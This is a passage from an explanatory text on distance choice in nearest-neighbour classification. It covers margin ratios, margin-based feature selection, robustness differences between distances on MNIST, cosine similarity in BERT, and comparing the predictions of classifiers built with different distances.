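Comparing margins between distances doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying a distance by ten multiplies its margins by ten, so Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues fix the scale in advance. Another option is to divide the distance to the nearest example of one class by the distance to the nearest example of any other, as in a ratio Boman describes. With the distance to the predicted class as the numerator, the ratio for the query at (0, 0) is 0.94 in l2, 0.75 in l-infinity and 0.67 in l1. A lower ratio means a clearer decision, so the l1 and l-infinity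 decisions are both fairly clear, but the two classifiers give opposite answers.

This objection is weaker when the margin takes true labels into account. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues leave out each training example in turn and measure its margin relative to its true class, so misclassified examples have negative margins. If the hospital did this with two equally common diagnoses, the margins would average about zero, showing that the record numbers are useless.

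They chose features using the sum of these margins. In an artificial problem where only three of ten features mattered, the sum rose as the weights in the distance approached the correct ones. When they classified photographs of faces as male or female, using 1,000 selected pixels gave 92.8% accuracy on new images, compared with 91.5% for all 5,100. So margins can help to choose the distance used to compute them, if labels that the classifier did not use for the prediction can count against that distance.

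Classifiers with similar held-out accuracy can still differ greatly in robustness, though. On MNIST, LMNN and Euclidean distance had almost the same error on unaltered images, but at an l2 radius of 0.5, LMNN's error was nearly six times as high.

Wang and colleagues found that difference because they measured robustness with a separate distance from the one that builds the boundary. The two distances can give quite different margins. After we halve the second feature in the first example, the query is 1.32 from the boundary in the new distance but 1.90 in the original l2. If errors in the two original features are equally likely and equally large in the task, 1.90 is the relevant figure.

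Human judgement can also provide an outside standard. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosine similarities from the language model BERT with people's ratings and found that the similarities were too low for frequent words. Margins measured in cosine distance alone would not have revealed this.

When several distances seem reasonable, one can build a classifier with each and compare their predictions. Unlike remeasuring the margins of a fixed classifier, this can move the boundary. Each classifier should have its own number of neighbours or bandwidth, and any with clearly worse held-out accuracy should be left out of the comparison.

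Suppose an l2 classifier and an l-infinity classifier each get 950 of 1,000 two-class cases right and disagree on 60. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, and both make 50 mistakes in total, so each is wrong in 30 of the 60. Reviewing these 60 cases would find 30 of each classifier's 50 mistakes, including any of those 30 with large margins. To tell how many disagreements come from the choice of distance, one can rebuild the l2 classifier on new samples of the training data and count how many predictions change even though the distance stays the same.

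As with remeasuring, each distance needs a good reason behind it. With enough features, some distance will flip almost any prediction by putting all its weight on a feature where the query happens to match an example of another class. Agreement between distances can also mislead if they all share the same flaw. For example, if the hospital compares patients only by record number, l1, l2 and l-infinity will always give the same diagnosis as each other.
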